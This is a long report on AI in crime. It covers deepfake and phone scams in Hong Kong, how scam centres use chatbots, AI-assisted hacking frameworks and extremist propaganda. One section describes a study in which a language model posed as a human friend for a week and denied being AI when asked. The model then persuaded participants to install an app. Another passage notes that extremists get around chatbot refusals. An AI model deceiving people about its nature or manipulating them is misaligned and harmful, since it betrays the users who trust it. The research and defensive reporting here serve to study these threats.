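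Deepfake frauds in Hong Kong have been few but sometimes very large, which makes sense because a victim who can move millions is worth a lot of preparation. In the city's largest single fraud of the first nine months of 2025, fraudsters used a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance to divert HK$145 million in virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. That case made up about 2.6 per cent of all money lost to fraud in the period.

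### Hong Kong's rise in phone scams

Hong Kong police recorded 3,766 phone scams from January to May 2026, 46 per cent more than a year earlier, Chief Inspector Ho Ming-wai said in July. Victims lost HK$720 million (about US$92 million), up 66 per cent. Fraud as a whole fell by 1 per cent in the first half of the year, according to TVB News' *HK logs 20,000 scam cases in Jan-Jun, totalling $3.5bn* (2026), so RTHK's *Scammers ring up the cash as case numbers spike 46pc* (2026) cannot be right in applying the 46 per cent increase to scams of every kind.

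The 46 per cent also depends on the starting point. Police counted 8,621 phone scams in all of 2025, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. Combining that total with the growth rate gives a rough count for each part of 2025.

| Period | Phone scams | Average per month | Share posing as customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | about 2,580 | 516 | not known |
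| June to December 2025 | about 6,040 | 863 | not known |
| January to May 2026 | 3,766 | 753 | 40% |
| August and September 2026 | over 3,900 | over 1,950 | about 80% |

Early 2025 was unusually quiet for phone scams in Hong Kong, and the monthly average in early 2026 was lower than later in 2025. The surge came in August and September 2026, when the average more than doubled. By November, phone scams had overtaken online shopping fraud as the city's largest fraud category, according to Metro HK's *電話騙案超越網購成香港最大詐騙類別* (2026).

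Callers posing as customer service staff were behind most of this surge. The secretary for security, Tang Ping-keung, described their methods in *首三季罪案升2.1%* (2026), a government news report. Some callers claim to be from a delivery company and send the victim to a fake bank website. Others offer a refund, then have the victim install a malicious app and hold a credit card against the back of the phone. The phone reads the card, and the fraudsters charge it remotely. Neither method requires a cloned voice or any other AI.

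Police have not attributed the rise to AI in these accounts. *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, states that police recorded no deepfake-related scams from January to May 2026, when phone scams rose by 46 per cent. The deepfake count may not cover every phone scam, because it appears in a passage on technology crime and the paper's breakdown of such crime has no row for phone scams. Police did mention AI in connection with investment fraud, telling TVB News in August that the fraudsters usually use AI-generated advertisements and websites.

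Some cases may still go uncounted, because a call normally leaves no recording and a victim who believed the voice may never learn that it was artificial. *Forged Realities* lists poor public awareness and the lack of a separate crime category among the reasons police in Southeast Asia record so few deepfake cases. Similarly, Hong Kong police keep no separate count of blackmail cases that involve AI, because they regard AI as a tool and not a type of crime, according to the Hong Kong government's *Regulating use of AI-generated synthetic content*.

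In a July 2026 case, fraudsters took over a man's WhatsApp account and sent his child voice messages asking for HK$1 million for a friend, then for another HK$2 million. The voice and manner of speaking seemed so like the father's that the child kept paying, and lost over HK$10 million before police made contact. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026) reports that police then warned that fraudsters may use AI to fake voices. Police did not say that these fraudsters had done so, though cloning is the most likely explanation.

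Unrecorded cases of cloning are unlikely to explain the surge in August and September, since about four in five of those callers posed as customer service staff. AI might have helped them write scripts or speak the victim's language, but the police accounts contain no evidence that it did.

### Defences

Some official advice still tells people to look and listen for flaws. The ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet by American bankers and the FBI, lists a flat or unnatural voice and too much blinking as warning signs. The listening experiments suggest that people who rely on such signs will miss many clones. The advice may even do harm if a victim takes a natural voice as proof that the caller is genuine.

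Interpol started a campaign on 19 October 2026 that puts more emphasis on checking. Its slogan is "Wait. Validate. Don't take the bait", and its three short videos are AI-generated. INTERPOL (2026) gives the examples of a colleague asking for a bank transfer on a video call, a relative in difficulty and an online relationship that seems real. The North Africa Post's *INTERPOL Warns Against AI Deepfake Scams* (2026) quotes Yasuhira, the head of Interpol's innovation centre, as saying that AI "is erasing the tell-tale signs of a scam". It is too early to know whether the campaign has changed what people do.

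The most widely useful check is to hang up and call the person or organisation back on a number the victim already has or can look up. This works however good the clone is, and also against a false bank clerk whose voice the victim has never heard. Fraudsters can fake the number on the screen, so it doesn't prove who is calling. Friends Against Scams, a British campaign, recommends using a different phone if possible, since criminals can sometimes hold the line open after the victim thinks the call has ended. The main difficulty is that callers try to stop victims from hanging up by saying that the matter is secret or that there is no time.

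A family code word is quicker because the victim can ask for it during the call. La Verdad Noticias' *Palabra segura contra deepfakes* (2026) reports that Interpol recommends one. Someone who has copied a voice from a public video will not know it. However, everyone has to remember the word under stress, and a caller pretending to be a frightened child can claim to have forgotten it. Families should keep it out of chat messages in case a fraudster takes over an account. A code word does not help against strangers, who made most of the calls in Hong Kong's 2026 surge.

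Hong Kong police suggest asking the other person on a video call to turn their head up, down and to each side. A prepared recording like the one in the Arup case would fail this test. Live face replacement might fail it too, but the test will become less reliable as the software improves.

Telephone companies can try to verify that a call comes from the number it displays. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number but does not identify the speaker. It would not have helped in the WhatsApp case, where the messages came from the father's real account. Hong Kong had real-name registration of SIM cards before the 2026 surge, so registration alone did not prevent it.

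Banks can also delay large or unusual transfers, which gives the victim time to check and the bank or the police time to intervene. The Arup employee paid over the course of a week and the WhatsApp victim in several instalments, so even a one-day delay after the first payment might have saved much of the money. Such delays also make some legitimate payments arrive late.

A delay works better if the bank knows which transfers to hold. Since November 2025, Hong Kong's banks have been allowed to share account information to alert each other to risky payments, according to The Standard's *Banks detect 2,686 scam cases in first nine months*. Ten banks had begun with corporate accounts and planned to add individual ones. These measures do not help the elderly victims who hand cash to a courier, unless a bank clerk asks what the withdrawal is for.

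## Romance scams and the centres that run them

Romance scammers work more slowly than phone scammers, and mostly by typed message. In one version, commonly called "pig butchering", the scammer steers the victim into a false investment instead of asking for a gift or a loan. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a December 2025 study of AI in these scams, calls this version "romance baiting" on the grounds that the common name is dehumanising.

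### From first message to blocked withdrawal

The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. In the hook, a worker contacts large numbers of people through dating profiles or with texts that seem meant for someone else. Within a few conversations, the worker must learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. It moves the rest to an encrypted app, away from the dating site's safeguards.

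The line is the long stage in which the worker builds trust. A trafficking survivor who had worked in Myawaddy, Myanmar, posed as a successful woman in her thirties from the beauty industry. Most men would not ask much about that business, and a woman with her own income would not seem to be after their money. The worker writes every day, asks about meals and sleep, and lets the target notice that some investments are going well.

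One victim refused to invest for a long time. The scammer praised this caution, then asked for help managing his own account and talked about a future home together. Ling Li, one of the researchers, describes the same trick in *Compound Capitalism*, an Ear to Asia podcast recorded in April 2026. People are wary of sending money to someone they have never met, so the scammer first lets them watch someone else's balance grow.

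In the sinker stage, senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a trading website that the gang controls. A former worker in Cambodia had heard that a copy of such a site, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping platform. The victim invests a small sum, sees a profit and can often withdraw some real money, so a successful test withdrawal does not show that the site is genuine. Staff then press the victim to invest more, and urgently. When the victim tries to take the money out, the site freezes the account, shows an error or demands a fee, and the gang steals any fee the victim pays.

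### How a scam centre divides the work

Ivan Franceschini, who also worked on the study, traces the industry to telephone fraud in Taiwan in the 1990s. Police pressure pushed the gangs to mainland China and then, in the early 2010s, to villas and hotel rooms in Southeast Asia. Later that decade they began sharing large sites, which let them split the cost of internet connections and bribes. The pandemic cut off their supply of Chinese workers just as they were expanding, and they turned to kidnapping and trafficking. One site at O'Smach, on Cambodia's border with Thailand, covers about 80 hectares and had 10,000 workers, according to OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026).

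Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers pieced together the structure of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar from survivors' sketches of the floor plan and staffing data that personnel officers confirmed. In that division, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the hook and the line, and the remaining 13 per cent handled the sinker, management, laundering and technology. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described a systematic handover from junior to senior staff.

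Scripts make this division possible. Workers with no experience copy and paste prepared dialogue, follow a playbook for answering objections and learn how to give a target "emotional value". Bosses can therefore replace a worker quickly, and the same scripts can serve as instructions for software.

Li says a typical worker spends 14 or 15 hours a day at the desk and cannot leave the compound. Workers who meet their targets may earn commission or a room of their own, while those who don't face invented debts, less food, confinement, beatings or sexual abuse. One survivor's family paid $40,000 to get them out of Myanmar.

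In Li's experience, few workers are purely victims or purely criminals. Most either arrived through traffickers and gave in under abuse, or came willingly for the pay and were then trapped. Any count of trafficked workers depends on whether it includes the second group.

### What AI does and what people still do

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. The researchers called a practice routine if at least 75 per cent of these insiders reported it, and emerging if fewer than 35 per cent did.

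Workers routinely used language models to translate, improve the tone of a draft, and write replies from the pasted chat history. One worker who spoke no English relied on ChatGPT for everything and could ask it for a particular emotional tone. The emerging practices were varied opening messages, shared libraries of prompts, and trials in which one worker answered several victims at once. No insider described a model running the whole trust-building stage by itself.

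Many survivors reached the researchers through charities, so the sample may not represent the industry, but another account is consistent with their findings. A Kenyan trafficked to KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, recalled that many of the hundreds of workers in his room used the free version of ChatGPT to write their messages, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025).

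By 2026 some centres had software that replaced the copying and pasting. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that worked with the Associated Press (AP), examined two sets of tools, one that translates more than 100 languages and another that combines 15 messaging platforms, generates automatic replies and passes victims from one scammer to the next. The tools also track employees' performance, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

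Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian whom traffickers took to Myanmar, used software of this kind to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman. He chatted with more than 100 people at a time and targeted some 50,000 in a month, according to ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), which cites records he smuggled out. If he worked 15 hours every day, he targeted a new person about every 32 seconds. At that rate, most could have received little more than a greeting, so the figure shows how many people one worker can contact but gives little indication of how many relationships he can sustain.

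Workers also use AI to make photographs. One insider described a team that could immediately produce a beach picture when a worker told a victim about a holiday. For video calls, workers go to a computer that replaces their face as they speak. A team of men posing as soldiers shared one such laptop so that they could all use the same persona.

Scam centres still need people to charm victims on camera, and the people they hire are known as "AI models". Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) reports that recruitment advertisements describe around a hundred live calls a day. *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes an October advertisement for a model in Pakistan, with night shifts and pay of $4,000 to $5,000 a month. Li mentions a seller of face-replacement software who promises to solve the problem that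 good-looking models are hard to find and expensive to manage, but the October advertisement suggests that some gangs still prefer to hire one.

The sinker also remains human work. It is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation, so bosses give it to their most skilled staff, who have to improvise when a victim resists and also manage the false platform and the laundering. The researchers expect this to continue even if software takes over the earlier stages.

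### Testing an AI partner against a human one

To find out whether a language model could build trust unaided, the researchers recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Four took part only in a pilot and ten dropped out, which left 14 women and 8 men. They believed they were in a study of online relationships and would text with two people on WhatsApp, but one of the two was the language model. They were to text with each for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days.

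The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular job. Both kinds of partner had similar personas and followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, with friendship in place of romance.

The software ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. Each morning it assembled a persona, the day's agenda, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. It broke long replies into short ones, added small typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. If the participant fell silent, it decided whether to write again. On day four it pretended to be ill. On day five it mentioned helping a friend with a productivity app, and on day seven it asked the participant to install it.

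Participants trusted the AI more. If they had trusted both partners equally, chance would produce a gap this large in the overall trust score about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The AI also scored higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). It led on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online settings (p = 0.085), but these differences were not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as a good listener.

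On the last day, 46 per cent of the 22 participants installed the app the AI asked them to, and 18 per cent installed the human partner's, or about ten people against four. The researchers do not report how many installed both. The difference is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, which gives a p-value of 0.03 on an exact test for paired answers. With any less overlap, the p-value is between 0.07 and 0.18.

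The human partners also recommended a puzzle app rather than a productivity app, and some participants may have had more use for a productivity app. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had reason to think any app they suggested was safe. This probably raised both rates, so neither can be used to predict how many people would install an app for a stranger, let alone hand over their savings.

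The researchers acknowledge that their human partners lacked the months of practice and the desperation of people in a scam centre. Software that is always responsive can more easily outperform staff who fit the chats into a working day. The study was also short, and its rules required participants to keep talking, whereas many real targets stop replying after the first few messages.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so participants had noticed differences and explained them away, although the researchers attributed the result to hindsight. One participant had asked whether the partner was using AI, and believed the denial. People who expect to meet AI online might be harder to fool.

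The experiment is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could hold people's interest for a week and win at least as much trust as lightly trained humans. The researchers describe 87 per cent of the work in scam centres as readily open to automation, but that figure is the proportion of staff in one division who worked on the first two stages. It covers everything those staff did, including tasks other than typing. Nobody measured how much of their working time a model could replace, so the figure doesn't show that software can do 87 per cent of the work.

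### The Hong Kong gang of 2024

In October 2024 Hong Kong police announced that they had broken up a deepfake romance scam that ran without a remote compound. They had raided a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit in the Hung Hom district and arrested 27 people. The gang had operated for more than a year and caused losses of over HK$360 million (about US$46 million), according to RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024). CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia* reports that the suspects were 21 men and six women aged 21 to 34, most of them well educated.

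Police said the gang first sent AI-generated photographs of attractive women, presented as having suitable jobs and education. If a victim asked for a video call, software changed the scammer's face and voice to match. The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* reports that six of those arrested were graduates allegedly recruited to build fake cryptocurrency platforms. The victims were in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore. CryptoPotato's *Hong Kong Police Bust Deepfake Romance Crypto Scam* adds that recruits learned from manuals in Chinese and English.

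The losses come to about US$1.7 million for each person arrested, though other gang members may have escaped. Police seized suspected proceeds and watches worth only about US$25,750. They did not estimate how much the gang would have made without deepfakes. The case shows that a small, skilled team in an ordinary city building could run every stage of the scam.

### The centres in 2026

Interpol's members passed a resolution on scam centres in 2025, and several governments have since raided them. Cambodia began a year-long crackdown in July 2025, and its new law against online scams took effect in April 2026, according to *Cambodia's crackdown on scams needs a concrete and durable strategy* (Chheang, 2026). In August the government announced that it had closed more than 700 compounds, that none remained, and that it was holding over 3,400 suspects for trial, according to *Cambodia says it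 shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (CNA, 2026).

Amnesty International had identified 86 operating compounds in April, up from 53 a year earlier, according to South China Morning Post's *Cambodia’s ‘performative’ crackdowns fail to stop scam centres* (2026). The authorities had intervened at only 24 of them, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). The government and Amnesty can hardly have meant the same thing by "compound". The government's claim that none remained also looks doubtful, because police in Phnom Penh carried out another operation against scam centres in September, less than four weeks later. Afterwards they let journalists try AI software for altering images.

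Soldiers in Myanmar raided KK Park in October 2025. An analyst at the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, told the American documentary programme Frontline that the site could not restart at the same scale but that the work might move elsewhere. By mid-2026, satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds deeper inside the country, according to ABC News.

Some gangs have left both countries. Le reports that Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026. In October, police in Vietnam charged 88 foreigners who had rented a hotel in June and brought equipment and data from Cambodia. They avoided Vietnamese staff and victims to escape notice, and police estimate that they took nearly $2 million. Le also mentions operations in Pakistan, Timor-Leste, Georgia and Nigeria.

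Many of the new groups are small. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, told Le that starting a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000, because sellers on Telegram now offer money laundering, databases and scripts. Scam operations have become easier to start mainly because of this market in criminal services, rather than AI. The people Hieu describes already had experience from Cambodia's scam centres.

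### Fewer workers or bigger centres?

AI lets each worker hold more conversations with victims, but a centre will need fewer workers only if the number of profitable conversations grows more slowly than the number each worker can hold. Suppose a centre has 1,000 workers who each hold 20 conversations, and AI raises that to 100. The centre could then keep up the same 20,000 conversations with 200 workers. But if better translation and lower costs make 150,000 conversations profitable, it will want 1,500 workers. Each worker also brings in more money, so bosses can afford to pay traffickers more for new ones.

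Full automation would break this link, but insiders told the researchers that in 2024 and 2025 trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for automated access to its models. The researchers noted that this access was getting cheaper, so the comparison may no longer hold. They also expect raids to speed up automation, because a gang that uses software instead of workers has no dormitories for police to find.

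Trafficking into the centres has continued to grow, which is the strongest sign that AI has not yet reduced their demand for workers. In July 2026 the UN's migration agency reported a sharp rise in the number of people trafficked into them, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). Farge's *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centers is surging* (2026) adds that they came from more than 80 countries. The Straits Times puts the workforce in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos at up to 300,000. OPB had given the same round number for the region in April, so it shows the size of the industry but not its growth. Franceschini also calls the work "still very labor intensive", despite the new tools.

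Some evidence points the other way. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian analyst who has reviewed thousands of job advertisements on Telegram, and a British research group that follows the same market told Le that more applicants now come forward willingly. Some post CVs listing their languages and the size of the teams they have managed. This is what one would expect if AI makes skilled staff more valuable than forced typists. But the crackdown could have the same effect, because it left thousands of experienced workers stranded without money or papers, and some are considering going back. Telegram also shows mainly people who are free to apply, so its advertisements do not contradict the UN's warning about trafficking.

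Raids and AI spread through the industry at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects using counts of compounds, arrests or advertisements. Staffing records from one gang before and after it adopted AI would be a better test. On the evidence up to late 2026, AI has made workers more productive but has not visibly reduced how many the gangs want. Automation could still reduce that number, but this would not necessarily help the victims of the scams, since a gang can release its typists and keep sending the same messages.

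## Computer break-ins aided by AI

Unlike a scammer, a hacker may not have to fool anyone, although phishing is one way into a network. In the weeks around the briefing, British and American agencies gave warnings much like Jetton's that the time for repairs was shrinking.

### The gap between discovery and repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do things the owner did not intend, such as reading a customer database. A patch is a change to the software that removes a flaw, usually delivered as an update. The gap between discovery and repair begins when somebody finds the flaw and ends when the organisation installs the patch. In that time, the attacker has to work out how to use the flaw and which networks still have it. The software's maker has to write the patch, and each customer has to install it, often after testing that it doesn't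 break anything else.

Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and releases the patch on the same day. A hundred organisations use the software, and they install the patch at an even pace over the next 30 days.

| Time attackers need to prepare | Organisations still without the patch | Average time until those organisations install it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 days | 20 | 3 days |
| 3 days | 90 | 13.5 days |
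| 3 hours | nearly all 100 | 15 days |

Organisations install the patch at the same speed in every row. Faster attackers find more of them unprotected and have longer to break into each one. An organisation that takes three weeks to install the patch is safe in the top row, but in the bottom row it would have to finish within three hours. If attackers find the flaw before the maker does, there is no patch to install, so even the quickest organisation is exposed.

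Darktrace, a company that sells network defences, observed automated attacks on one vulnerability within days of its announcement. Attackers broke into one vulnerable cloud system less than two minutes after it went online. Darktrace found malicious software written by AI in related attacks, but the speed alone does not prove that AI was involved, because ordinary scanning software also works around the clock.

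### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a weakness can mean discovering a flaw that nobody knew about, or checking which known flaws a particular network still has. Using a flaw to break in takes further work. AI may speed up these tasks by different amounts.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical benefit for finding them was unclear. An advance in exploitation alone would still shorten the preparation time in the table. It would mostly endanger organisations that are slow to fix known flaws, and the right response would be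 to install updates promptly.

The evidence on finding flaws has since become stronger. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had received patches for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

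When a software maker fixes a flaw, the fix protects only customers who install it. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have been in old software for years. An IT department that can handle ten urgent updates a month may fall behind when it gets a hundred, even if attackers become no faster.

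Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then found that two models could solve the hardest hacking test it had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the institute had not planted a flaw in the test network, so the models had to find their own way in. On 1 December the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. The test covered only what the best models can do, so it does not show which models criminals are using.

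### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many of the autumn's attackers used what security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks. The operator gives the software a goal, and it divides the goal into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose its next step, often attacking many targets at once. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

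The best-known framework is ARTEX, a free penetration testing tool released in July. Attackers adopted it within weeks. Its developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating. By late November, a search of internet records had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible online, nine in ten of which had first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

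The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had told it of incidents involving AI attack frameworks, which attackers ran on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no number for these incidents. The NCSC said that the frameworks' activity is easy to detect, but that future ones may be stealthier. If so, the number of detected attacks could fall even as the actual number rises.

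The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns that have targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order told American agencies to use the term. The FBI, too, observed AI use, relying on its own investigations and on reports from victims and others. It looks for very fast decisions, quick correction of failed attempts and traces left by ARTEX. The traces are better evidence than the speed, because a conventional program might be just as fast.

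The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks, without giving a number or separating failed attempts from successful break-ins. Security companies have published more detail on two campaigns:

- Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in an attack through the American software company ConnectWise. Its AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access, which gives an intruder wide control, in under three hours.
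- CrowdStrike linked the same tool to Vapor Panda, a group based in China that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine of them. That is a success rate of less than 5 per cent, but as with mass phishing, a low rate matters less to the attacker when each attempt is cheap.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). This was about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Observers infer that many of the breaches involved AI, but the figure counts breaches of every kind. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of reports can grow faster than the number of attacks.

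These cases bear on whether AI mainly lets new people commit crimes or helps existing criminals do more. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. It mentions thieves who took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, but not how skilled they were. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda were organised groups that gained speed and reach from AI.

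Anthropic found some evidence that AI has lowered the barrier to computer break-ins when it studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out for how they orchestrated the AI's work, and no longer for their technical skill. The sample covers only users Anthropic caught, and it ends before the autumn attacks.

### The attacks in Hong Kong

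In October and November hackers broke into dozens of organisations in Hong Kong, including the airline Cathay Pacific, the payment company Octopus and a private hospital. The largest breach described in ChinaTechNews' *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Hit Hong Kong Government Ticketing System, Hospital and Major Firms* (2026) was at URBTIX, the government's ticketing service. An intruder got into a contractor's system, exposing the names, phone numbers and email addresses of about 1.3 million users. The system held no identity card numbers, and it masked credit card details.

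The privacy commissioner, Ada Chung, received 339 reports of data breaches from January to 29 November, up from 225 in the same period of 2025. Hacking accounted for 165 of them, up from 76, according to *為中小企提供免費AI保安掃描* (2026), a bulletin from the government's news service, 香港政府新聞網. Chung's separate figures for the period since October allow a comparison of monthly averages within 2026.

| Type of breach report | January to September | October to 29 November |
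|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 88 (10 a month) | 77 (39 a month) |
| Other causes | 129 (14 a month) | 45 (23 a month) |

Hong Kong does not require organisations to report breaches, and the publicity probably prompted more of them to report. That would explain why reports of breaches with other causes also rose by more than half. But reports of hacking roughly quadrupled, so most of that increase is probably real.

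Police said on 27 November that criminals had used AI tools to quickly collect customer records in bulk, ChinaTechNews reports. Three days later Sun Dong, the secretary for innovation, technology and industry, said that hackers using agentic AI now need less than half an hour to get into a network, down from weeks or months. Sun gave no case to support this, and it is a bigger change than even Microsoft's figure of under three hours suggests.

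At the same press conference, Lam Cheuk-ho, a police chief superintendent, said the force had handled 46 incidents in October and November. Lam listed late updates, flaws in remote connections and leaked staff logins among the causes, according to National Business Daily's *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件* (2026). All of these problems existed long before AI. The public accounts do not explain how police established that the attackers used AI, and an ordinary program can also copy a database quickly. It is plausible that the attackers used AI, given what British and American agencies were seeing at the time, but this remains an inference.

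### How far ordinary defences help

The NCSC found that AI-assisted attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. It judged that the frameworks made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. CISA likewise concluded that the frameworks change the speed of attacks but not the techniques.

This fits Jetton's advice to install updates promptly and require multifactor authentication. Updates would have dealt with the outdated systems in Hong Kong, and a second proof of identity makes a leaked staff password much less useful. Neither measure closes a connection that an organisation has left open to the internet by mistake. Of the 30 Hong Kong incidents the police counted earlier, 11 involved flaws in the interfaces through which programs exchange data. An update fixes such a flaw only if someone else maintains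 the software; otherwise the organisation has to find and correct it itself.

Multifactor authentication also protects people's accounts better than those used by programs. Many programs sign in to other systems automatically with a stored key, with no one to confirm the login on a phone. The FBI warns that attackers are taking over such machine accounts, as Storm-0940 did when it used ConnectWise's own application identities to reach customers. The FBI recommends replacing permanent keys with ones that expire quickly and allow only a specific task. It also advises organisations to let software cut off a compromised account at once and have staff review the decision afterwards, because an attack may be over before anyone reads the alert.

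Although nearly all the attacks were preventable, organisations may not prevent similar ones. A large company may have thousands of accounts and connections, and an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot. The NCSC notes that a forgotten key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but AI can now find it in minutes. Many organisations were safe only because nobody had taken the time to look. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

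Defenders can run the same cheap searches on their own systems. Hong Kong's response to the attacks includes AI scans of high-risk government systems and free one-off scans for small businesses and non-profit groups, according to 香港政府新聞網's *18項強化網絡安全措施陸續推出* (2026). The government expects to pay about HK$1,200 (about US$154) per scan and aims to cover some 3,000 organisations in three months. A scan only shows what to repair, and the small firms may have no one to do the repairs.

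## Terrorist propaganda, recruitment and attack planning

At the December briefing, Muñoz González spoke of terrorists using AI to make propaganda and find recruits. Supporters of terrorist groups clearly make propaganda with AI, but there is little sign that it has brought in more recruits. Investigators have also described attackers who asked chatbots for help with planning, though only a small number, and neither account of her remarks mentions this use.

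### Propaganda

Generative AI lets an untrained supporter of a terrorist group make a poster, a song or a news video in minutes, and translate it into languages they do not speak. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* traces how this began among supporters of the jihadist group Islamic State (IS), who started making images around 2023. After IS gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, one supporter circulated a video bulletin in which an AI-generated newsreader reported the attack, a format that makes a claim of responsibility look like journalism.

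The bulletin started an argument among IS supporters about whether they were allowed to use tools trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos they blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a ban on creating lifelike beings. A supporter of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan published similar bulletins in May 2024. Other supporters have used AI for chants, artificial speech and translation, and official IS media appear to have used it for images and translation.

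That branch was also the first to give its followers official guidance. In June 2025 its magazine declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the declaration, possibly because other jihadist groups had ridiculed it. The advice was naive, with a second article suggesting that followers ask a chatbot for business ideas, such as a modest fashion label. Broekaert and Clarke ran a passage of the guidance through detection software, which classed it as entirely AI-written.

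The far right has used AI at least as much. In its 2025 report, the EU police agency Europol described "unprecedented levels" of AI-made propaganda and hate speech, especially in far-right circles, according to Threat Beat's *Europol warns of online cult communities*. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) added that much of this material was hate speech and "awful but lawful" content, because most AI tools refuse to make anything illegal. Some users get around the refusals and share their methods. The police usually have no power to have lawful posts removed, so the decision falls to the platform.

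In 2025 Europol and national authorities assessed 81,862 pieces of online content in connection with terrorism and sent hosting companies 61,412 referrals, which are requests to review an item. These totals do not separate AI-made items from the rest, so it is unknown how much AI has added.

Producing more propaganda also does not increase its audience proportionally. Suppose a group's posts get a million views a month from people who already follow such material. If the group doubles its output, those people have no more time to watch it, so total views might rise by only a tenth. Translation, by contrast, reaches people who could not have understood the original. It may be AI's most useful contribution to propaganda, even though fake newsreaders attract more attention.

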